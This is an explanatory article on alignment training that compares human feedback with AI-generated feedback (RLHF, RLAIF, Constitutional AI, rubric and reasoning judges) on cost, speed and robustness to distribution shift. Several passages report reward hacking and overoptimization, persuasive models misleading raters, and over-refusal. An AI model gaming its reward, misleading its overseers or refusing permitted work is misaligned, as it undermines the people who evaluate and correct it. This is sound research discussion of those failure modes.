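# Human feedback and AI-generated feedback in alignment training: scalability, iteration speed and robustness to distribution shift

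## The two sources of feedback and the three criteria

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After this pretraining, the model can continue a document fluently but often handles a plain request badly. Alignment training then shapes whether the model follows instructions, tells the truth and declines to help with harm. This training needs a signal about which behaviour is good. At first, paid workers supplied most of that signal by writing example answers and choosing between answers that a model had written. Developers now increasingly use other language models to supply it too.

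Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for training on feedback from people. Developers use people's comparisons of a model's responses to learn a reward, then train the model to score well on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the method's present form to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same process, but a language model makes some or all of the comparisons. Synthetic alignment is a broader term for any alignment training whose labels, scores, example responses or documents come from a model.

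In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides post-training (the training that follows pretraining) into imitation of example answers, preference training such as RLHF, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. When a program can check the answer, training doesn't need a rater, so the choice between human and AI feedback matters most for qualities like tone, honesty and harmlessness, which a person or a model has to judge.

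Advocates of AI feedback claim that it scales further, shortens research cycles and holds up better when conditions change. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which measurement one uses.

### One prompt through RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses the question "Do you know who the South African president is?" as its running example. The question comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models.

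The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to prompts and developers train the model to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern for much later work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). SFT teaches the model to answer, and to do so in the right format, but it is a slow way to teach anything subtler. An ideal answer takes time to write, and for politeness or tone there is no single correct text to copy. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

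This is why raters compare responses. In the PRISM example, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that officeholders change and that the reader should check a recent source. The human rater chose GPT-4's answer. The next step uses only that choice, which doesn't show whether the rater preferred the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

From many such choices developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). They usually make it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

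loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Here y_preferred is the response the rater chose and y_rejected is the other one. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, applying σ to the difference between two responses' scores gives the predicted probability that a person prefers the first to the second. Suppose the rater chose the Ramaphosa answer and the reward model scores it 2 points above the Zuma answer. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then about 0.88, and the loss is small, about 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 2.13, and training would raise the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would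 change nothing. A high score therefore means that a response is better than the alternatives in the data, not necessarily that it is good.

Ouyang and colleagues sped up the collection of comparisons by having labelers rank four to nine responses at a time for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model in training, which the field calls the policy and writes as π, answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

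E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

E is the average over prompts x and over responses y generated by the policy. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, normally the SFT model from which the policy started. If the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, the logarithm is positive and lowers the objective. β, a positive number that the developers choose, sets how strongly the objective penalises this drift. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

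The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. Casper and colleagues report that without it, language models trained this way often end up producing nonsense that scores well, an extreme case of overoptimization. Ouyang's team also included some ordinary text prediction in the training to limit the drop in performance on public benchmarks.

No person looks at the answers during this last stage. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the raters' preferences could reach the policy only through the reward model. Labelers still preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the unaligned model it was fine-tuned from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

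### Where a model can replace a person

The pipeline contains several separate jobs, and a developer can hand over any of them.

| Job | Who did it for InstructGPT | What a model can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | Customers and labelers | Write new prompts, often from a few examples |
| Writing responses | Labelers wrote the demonstrations; models wrote the answers for ranking | Write the demonstrations as well |
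| Comparing responses | Labelers | Pick the better response as an AI judge, a language model with instructions to compare or score |
| Scoring responses during reinforcement learning | A reward model trained on human rankings | Score each response directly, with no separate reward model |
| Writing documents | No counterpart | Write articles, stories and reports about how an AI should behave, for the model to train on |

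The table shows that ordinary RLHF was already partly synthetic, since models wrote the answers that people ranked. It also shows that replacing human comparisons with AI ones changes only the source of the label "preferred", while the loss and the objective stay the same. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using written principles to guide the model's own critiques and comparisons, makes this replacement for harmlessness. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings on several dimensions, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) notes.

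AI feedback still depends on people. Casper and colleagues observe that the judging models learned from human text and that humans write their instructions. They also report that people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time in three sets of experiments. For comparison, InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which leaves 27% disagreement. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but an AI judge that disagrees with a person in a fifth of cases may be doing about as well as a second person would.

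### Scalability

People use this word for two quite different things.

One criterion is the cost and volume of labels, measured by the price of a label at a stated quality and the number of labels a team can get in a given time. The quality has to be stated because bad labels are cheap. Human labels are less expensive than their critics suggest, at least at InstructGPT's scale. Ouyang and colleagues describe the cost of alignment as "modest relative to pretraining", and the computing for their largest final model came to 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 for GPT-3. But to limit costs, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, and the team thought it prohibitively expensive to have people supervise a model on every task it performs. Casper's group finds that the more long conversations a dataset includes, the fewer or worse the labels a fixed budget buys.

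The other sense of scalability is whether supervision stays accurate as the policy grows more capable, which researchers call scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to provide reliable labels, reward signals or critiques even after models reach broadly human-level performance. This is hard to test because a supervisor who cannot judge the answers cannot judge the supervision either. The paper addresses this with sandwiching, an experimental design based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than the non-expert participants but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end.

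A simplified trial replaced the experts with ready-made answer keys. Participants answered 100 difficult exam questions, or 100 questions about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to consult. They could chat with an assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The sample was only four people per task, after the team excluded one outlier from each group who could beat the model unaided, and the models of 2022 were far weaker than today's. The design is now more useful than the numbers, and it also applies to AI judges. Researchers can give a judge a task with a hidden answer key, make the policy stronger, and measure whether the judge stays accurate.

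Feedback can easily be scalable in one sense but not the other. If a judge shares the policy's blind spots, it can produce a million labels at little cost, but they will repeat the same error. Human raters also miss errors. Casper's group cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

### Iteration speed

Iteration speed is how long a team takes to go from deciding that the model should behave differently to having a model trained on the new objective and test results the team is willing to act on.

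The InstructGPT project made such a change. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how somebody would use the text. They then asked more specific questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class. InstructGPT's contractors went through a screening test and onboarding, and had a shared chat room for questions. With human raters, a revision like this requires new instructions, some retraining and, if it affects the training data, a new round of labels. With an AI judge, the team edits a prompt and reruns the labelling.

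But labelling is only one stage of the cycle. The team still has to retrain the reward model if there is one, rerun the reinforcement learning and evaluate the outcome, and AI labelling speeds up none of these steps. If labelling takes four weeks of a six-week cycle, cutting it to an afternoon shortens the cycle to about two weeks, a threefold gain. The cycle gets shorter still only if the team also accepts AI judgements in its final tests, which is a separate decision with its own risks. A fair measurement would therefore report the time taken by the whole cycle and by each stage, for projects of similar size.

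### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Three kinds of shift matter here, and a method can handle one well and the others badly.

**Drift during training.** The reward model learns from responses written by an earlier model. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, it begins to write kinds of responses that the reward model has rarely or never seen. InstructGPT was exposed to this problem because most of its comparisons came from SFT models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

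Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a ceiling on the damage. Let L be the reward model's mean squared error on the data it trained on, measured against the true reward. Then the gap between the policy's objective under the learned reward and under the true one is at most

C × √L, where C = √(1 + χ²)

and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, here between the policy's current prompts and responses and those in the reward model's training data. If the two match, C is 1. Suppose that one style of answer makes up 10% of the labelled responses and the policy comes to use it half the time, with nothing else changed. C is then about 1.7. If that style made up only 1% of the labelled responses, C is about 5, and a typical error of 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 could become a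 gap of up to 0.5. For responses that could never have occurred in the labelled data, the bound offers no guarantee at all. C itself is at most the product of a factor for changed prompts and a factor for changed responses, which helps in working out where a problem comes from.

This formula does not depend on who made the labels. More labels of the same old responses may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that when the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

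One can measure drift by comparing the reward with an independent standard on the policy's current outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for an AI judge on questions with an answer key. Over 100 training steps of a small model, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so on average the policy had not found answers that the judge scored too highly. Most alignment goals have no answer key. For these, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) suggests the next best option, which is to track disagreement among several checkers and look for responses with a very high reward but weak independent support.

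A deployed model meets requests, languages, tools and attackers that its training did not cover. Casper and colleagues stress that a policy can fail in these situations even if every training reward was correct, because it may have learned a wrong goal that coincided with the right one during training. A test of robustness to such shifts is informative only if it specifies what changed. InstructGPT's main test set used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training, which is a mild shift. Requests about code or in languages other than English were a larger shift, as over 96% of the data was English, but the team reported only hand-picked examples for these, not measurements.

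Often several things change at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* moved reward models from one preference dataset to another and found that they performed worse. The datasets differed in prompt length, response source and annotation rules, so the paper does not attribute the drop to any one of them. Similar caution applies to any trial in which the AI-labelled data is also fresher or broader than the human-labelled data.

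A reward model that fits one group of people may fit another badly. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on the groups in training to 69.6% on the group left out. The drop is small, but all five groups came from one pool of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the gap between that pool and the public could be much wider. Casper's group adds that standard methods treat disagreement between raters as noise, so the majority's preferences win out. An AI judge replaces the pool with one fairly uniform set of preferences, which hides the disagreement that still exists among the model's eventual users. The direct way to measure these differences is to test the accuracy of the reward model or judge on each group separately, including groups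 that had no part in the training.

### Solved, or moved elsewhere?

The most confident case for synthetic methods comes from a series of posts by Jean Michel Sarr. In *What Works in Synthetic Alignment* (2025), he scores seven limitations of RLHF. He marks three as solved: scalability and cost, research velocity, and distribution shift, though the last requires extra compute. He gives partial marks to the other four (reward hacking, inconsistent raters, whose values the model represents, and adaptation after deployment). A companion post, *Why RLHF Can't Scale* (2025), calls the economics of human feedback "an insurmountable ceiling".

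Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues catalogued problems with RLHF. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could fix it, and fundamental if fixing it would require something other than RLHF. Some fundamental problems involve the human raters, since they cannot evaluate very difficult work and a persuasive model can mislead them. Others would arise with any learned reward, so replacing the raters with an AI judge does not remove them. A reward model can generalise badly even when every label is correct, and strong optimization against an imperfect reward tends to exploit its flaws.

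The two positions conflict less than one would expect from their titles. Casper's group grants that automated feedback can make training substantially more practical and cheaper, which is most of what Sarr means by scalability. They also consider the drift between policy and reward model tractable, and describe collecting fresh labels during training as the usual remedy. Sarr's evidence on distribution shift concerns the same remedy. He cites an experiment in which a method that drew new responses from the current policy beat both training on a fixed dataset and RLAIF, winning 58% of human comparisons. RLAIF also uses AI labels, so those labels alone can hardly explain the win, and fresher data seems the likelier cause. AI judges make fresh labels much cheaper, but a team with enough money could collect equally fresh labels from people.

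Sarr writes that iteration cycles have shrunk "from months to days" but gives no timings of comparable projects. His verdict on distribution shift covers drift during training but not new settings after deployment. His scorecard lists differences between groups of people under another heading, as an open problem.

Sarr and Casper and colleagues disagree mainly about oversight of very capable models. Sarr considers the difficulty of judging expert work "logistical and economic", because the right specialists exist but assembling them is slow and expensive. A cheap and competent AI judge would solve that problem. Casper and colleagues think the limit is human ability, and that even perfect information and extra time would not remove it. On their view, the judge would have to be better than the people checking it, and they see no way for AI feedback alone to solve this, because somebody must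 first make sure that the judge is aligned.

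## How AI feedback is produced

Lambert describes Constitutional AI as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF. Most later procedures keep its overall structure and change one step.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. They began with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would go along with almost any request. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then gave the model a written instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote a critique saying that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Given a second instruction to rewrite the answer, the model advised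 against the hack.

The team ran four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt. Each round used one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16. Some principles covered harm in general, while others covered specific concerns, such as whether an answer was suitable for young children.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful, with most of the improvement coming from the first revision. In large models, asking for a revision without a critique made little difference, but the team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

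The team then applied supervised fine-tuning to a pretrained model, using the revised answers mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

The fine-tuned model then generated two answers to each harmful prompt. The team gave a separate feedback model the conversation, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and one principle from a second list of 16. Under one of these principles, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to the two letters as the label. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF, with a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model).

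The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The original helpful model had also learned from human labels. People wrote the principles, about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and some worked examples. The team added the examples because the model sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique. So the experiment tested whether a model could replace human judgement about harm, but not about helpfulness.

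Crowdworkers evaluated the models by conversing with two at a time and choosing the better reply. The team converted these choices into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Among the 52-billion-parameter models, crowdworkers rated the constitutional models as more harmless than the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Having the feedback model reason before giving its verdict made the final policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

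This comparison probably overstates the advantage of AI feedback. When Anthropic collected its human harm labels, it asked only for the more harmless response, and crowdworkers often preferred flat refusals. For the new test, the team told crowdworkers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained its objection. The model trained on human labels was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned, and some of its deficit may come from the old instructions rather than from the use of human labels.

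With too much training, the constitutional models became harsh or added stock reassurance to their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is a mild form of overoptimization. The team rewrote some principles to discourage over-reaction, which seemed to help.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether a model can recognise the better of two responses. Of the 438 pairs in the test, 221 came from earlier work, and models could already get well over 90% of those right. The researchers wrote the other 217, which were harder and mostly about subtle harms. They compared preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that treated each pair as a multiple-choice question. Larger language models did better, and reasoning before answering helped them considerably. At 52 billion parameters, their performance was approaching that of the human-trained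 preference models, and the trend suggested that larger ones would be competitive. The researchers supplied the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with Anthropic's staff rather than with the public.

### Labelling a pair of responses

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) replaced every human preference label in three tasks with one from Google's PaLM 2, which had no special training as a judge. The resulting policies roughly matched RLHF on summarising Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue, and beat it on harmless dialogue.

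The prompt contains an instruction, sometimes a few worked examples, the post with two candidate summaries, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". The model would naturally continue with "1" or "2". The researchers read off the probability it assigns to each instead of having it write one, so they can tell a close call from an easy one.

Researchers can simply ask the model which summary is better, or first define coherence, accuracy and coverage in the prompt. They can also have the model reason before giving a verdict. To do this, they first prompt it for an explanation, then add that explanation and the usual ending to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

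For summaries, the best prompt combined a detailed instruction with reasoning and no examples. Its labels agreed with human ones 78.0% of the time, against 76.1% for the bare question. Extra computation did not always help. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instruction cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts also lowered it, to between 72.8% and 76.2% depending on how random the sampling was. For harmless dialogue, the best prompt was a short instruction with two examples. Because the best prompt depends on the task, a team has to test prompts on its own task against at least some human labels.

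Judges also tend to favour a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues therefore ask about every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and average the results. Here is an invented example with summaries A and B:

| Pass | Order | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | After rescaling to sum to 1 | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, then B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 |
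| Second | B, then A | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.55 |

The average share for A is 0.65, so the label is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. This is a soft label, whereas a single human choice would give a hard label of 1 and 0. The reward model's loss becomes

loss = −0.65 log σ(d) − 0.35 log σ(−d)

where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.65, which means a gap of about 0.62. If the reward model currently puts A 2 points ahead, training on this pair narrows the gap. A hard label for A would keep widening it, however close the choice had been. If the judge gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes first, the average is 0.5 and the pair teaches the reward model nothing about which is better. That is better than teaching it something false, but it wastes both calls.

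Bai and colleagues found that soft labels, which are probabilities, worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1. But a model that reasons before choosing an option gives that option a probability close to 100%, which makes the label nearly hard. They therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Clamping 99% to 60% reduces the target gap between the two responses' scores from about 4.6 points to 0.4. Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

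### Scoring responses directly

With direct scoring, there is no need to label pairs in advance or train a reward model. Lee and colleagues call their version direct-RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response and the judge's prompt asks for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The researchers take the probability of each possible score, rescale the ten probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the weighted mean:

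s(y | x) = 1 × P(1 | y, x) + 2 × P(2 | y, x) + … + 10 × P(10 | y, x)

Suppose the judge gives a summary a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. The score is the weighted mean, 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Another summary might get 30%, 50% and 20%, for a score of 6.9. The weighted mean distinguishes the two summaries, whereas both would get a 7 if the judge wrote down only the most likely score. A final step converts the score to a range from −1 to 1. If the conversion is linear, 7.1 becomes about 0.36.

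Direct scoring avoids one source of drift because an off-the-shelf judge, unlike a reward model, was not trained on an early policy's responses. However, the judge has to run throughout training, which encourages teams to use a smaller one. Lee and colleagues labelled pairs with the large version of PaLM 2 but used the extra-small version for direct scoring to save computation. When labelling summary pairs, the extra-small model agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one.

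### Rubrics

A rubric specifies what the judge should assess, whereas a request for a score from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as an explicit, structured set of criteria for assessing a model's output. Some rubrics score several qualities separately, such as accuracy and style. Others break quality down into yes-or-no items, as in the rule-based rewards of 2024.

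In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such checklists to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. In one version, a judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

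One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. Suppose a response does the sum and recommends the full 780 at once:

| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Met? |
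|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains the partial correction | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps, then the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit (a measure of the acidity) | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

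The response earns 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38. Getting the dose right would have added only 0.19. A rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reprints defines an essential item as one whose "omission invalidates the response", but under a weighted sum, a response that omits such an item can still earn reward. To apply the definition literally, a team would need to set the whole reward to zero when an essential item fails.

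Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This method did best overall, beating plain 1-to-10 scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench may favour a model trained on rubrics because it also uses rubrics for scoring. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but can't come from a shared format. Using one fixed list of general criteria for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each question. Removing the rubric weights made little difference, changing the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

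Work from 2026 varies these choices. The prompt template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) allows the answer "part" as well as yes and no. It also calls for criteria that a policy cannot satisfy with keywords or length alone. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares a judge that sees one criterion per call with one that returns all its verdicts in a single call. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) returns to the constitutional idea with a much longer text. Its judge reads all of Claude's published constitution, explains in two or three sentences which of several responses fits it best, and names the winner. The paper also derives rubric items from the constitution and gives them adjustable weights, so a developer can see how the reward trades one value against another.

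### Judges that reason first

According to Lambert, it is now more common to have a judge explain its reasoning before choosing between A and B than to read the probabilities of A and B directly. Reasoning judges tend to be more accurate, but the evidence that this makes them better for training is mixed.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason before answering with judges that give only an answer, using creative writing as the task. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories ordered by readers' votes, then used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges of both kinds. They used each smaller judge to train policies through online direct preference optimization. In this method, the current policy writes two new stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and an update makes the chosen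 story more likely relative to the other, with no separate reward model. They showed the judge every pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the verdicts cancelled out.

On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But when the judges were used to train policies, the answer-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 Elo points at the policies' peaks. A reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, also produced a stronger policy than a later version with 82.3%.

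There are good reasons not to conclude that reasoning makes judges worse. The reasoning and answer-only judges were trained by different methods. The reference judge was itself an answer-only model from the same family, so it may have similar preferences to the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only policy's story 42 times, or about half the time. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line.

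*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Policies trained with ordinary judges earned ever higher rewards from those judges, but their scores from a separate gold-standard judge eventually fell, while policies trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with it. Here too, the final scores came from another model. The two studies don't settle which kind of judge is better for training, but Raychev's result is a reason to choose a judge by training a small policy with it and checking the output, rather than by accuracy on a fixed test alone.

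### Computation and human writing

The procedures differ in how often a model has to run and when:

| Procedure | When it runs | Model calls | What people write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | Before training | Nine per prompt for four revisions, including the first answer | Principles and worked examples |
| Labelling pairs | Before training the reward model | Two per pair | Judging instructions |
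| Direct scoring | Throughout reinforcement learning | One per response | A description of the scale |
| Rubric with one overall score | Throughout reinforcement learning | One per response, plus one per prompt to write the rubric | Instructions for writing rubrics, and preferably reference answers |
| Rubric checked item by item | Throughout reinforcement learning | One per criterion per response, plus one per prompt to write the rubric | The same, and the weights |

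Labelling pairs takes relatively few model calls because it is done only once. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, labelling about 92,000 pairs in both orders takes roughly 184,000 calls, after which a small reward model does the scoring. Their reinforcement learning made eight passes over about 117,000 posts, so direct scoring would need over 900,000 calls with one response per post in each pass, although each call would be short.

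Checking each rubric item separately costs more because it takes more judge calls. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, so a rubric of average length needs 120 judge calls per prompt, compared with 16 if each response gets one overall score. In their tests, the single overall score also performed better. The main reason to check items separately is that a developer can then see which criterion a response failed. Rubrics improved the accuracy of judges of every size, and the smallest gained most, so they can save money by making a small judge more useful.

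Reasoning adds compute to each call, since the judge has to generate its explanation one token at a time. In Lee's setup, the explanations averaged only 61 tokens after a prompt of 830, but a judge trained to reason at length can write far more. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reduces this compute by first taking five quick answers in parallel and having the judge reason at length only if they disagree too much.

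Someone always has to write the principles, scales or rubric instructions, which are short. It is less clear whether experts also need to supply something for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. Plain 1-to-10 scoring reached 23.9%, rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer reached 32.0%, rubrics written by people reached 34.8%, and rubrics that a model wrote after reading a reference answer reached 35.9%. On this test, a model could write rubrics about as well as people could when it had a good answer to work from.

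## Head-to-head tests and how to read them

The most direct way to compare human and AI feedback is to train two policies that differ only in whether humans or an AI labelled the comparisons, then ask people which policy they prefer. The best-known test of this kind, by Lee and colleagues, first came out in 2023. Liu and colleagues still cite it in their 2026 survey as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback.

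### Lee and colleagues' results

The team started from datasets in which people had already compared pairs of responses, with over 40,000 pairs for each of the three tasks (Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue). For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that the large version of PaLM 2 gave to the same pairs. The reward models and policies were all extra-small PaLM 2 models, and within each task both policies began from the same fine-tuned baseline.

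Using the same pairs meant that neither policy's feedback covered fresher responses or a wider range of prompts than the other's. Many later comparisons lack this important control.

For summaries and helpful dialogue, raters saw a new prompt with a response from each policy and ranked the responses, with no ties allowed:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-corrected |
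|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The correction accounts for people's tendency to favour longer responses. The RLAIF policy's summaries averaged 164 characters, the RLHF policy's 161 and the baseline's 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for responses of equal length. For summaries, this removes more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline. It may remove too much, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post. The comparison between RLAIF and RLHF changes much less because their summaries were about equally long.

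For harmless dialogue, many responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank, so raters marked each one as harmless or harmful. They marked 88% of RLAIF responses as harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. With the length correction, the figures are 91%, 78% and 64%.

The gap in harmless rate is the only clear difference between the two kinds of feedback in the study, but it's hard to say what caused it. Anthropic's crowdworkers provided the human labels, whereas Lee's raters scored the final policies. PaLM 2's labels may have been closer to those raters' judgments of harm. The harmless rate also doesn't measure helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

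Policies with equal win rates can still have different faults. Lee and colleagues read through the summaries and noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age for the post's author, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Blind ratings of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference between the policies, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference.

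### What else could explain the tie

The main labeller was far larger than the policy, so the results show that a large model's labels can improve a smaller model, but not that a model can improve using labels from one its own size. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary task with an extra-small labeller, the same size as the policy. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large labeller. After length correction, both figures are 59%. Lee and colleagues did not report comparing the policy from the same-size labeller directly with RLHF.

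Direct scoring, which skips the reward model, did better with the same extra-small judge. Its policy beat the baseline on summaries 74% of the time and beat the same-size RLAIF policy 60% of the time (65% and 56% after length correction). On helpful dialogue it beat the baseline 66% of the time, with feedback from the same model the policy started from rather than a stronger one.

The reward models' accuracy gives a different picture from the policies' win rates. On held-out human comparisons, the models trained on human labels were more accurate in all three tasks:

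| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Which policy did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Neither |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | Neither |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | RLAIF |

One likely reason is that the held-out labels came from the same pool of people as the training labels. A reward model trained on human labels therefore scores higher for learning that pool's habits, including any that other raters don't share. But this may not be the full explanation, because accuracy was also a poor guide when Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the AI labeller. Labels from a short prompt produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, while labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning produced one with 74.2%. Raters nevertheless preferred the detailed prompt's policy 59% of the time, so choosing labels by reward-model accuracy would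 have meant choosing the worse set.

A language model also helped choose the RLHF policy that the raters saw. To pick the final version of each policy, the team took four checkpoints with high rewards, used an off-the-shelf model to compare their responses with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples. They did this for both RLAIF and RLHF, which is fair in one sense, but a cleaner test would have left the choice to people. I expect the effect was small.

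### How many judgments a tie needs

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries or helpful dialogue. This does not show that the two methods perform equally well, because a small test will usually miss a small difference.

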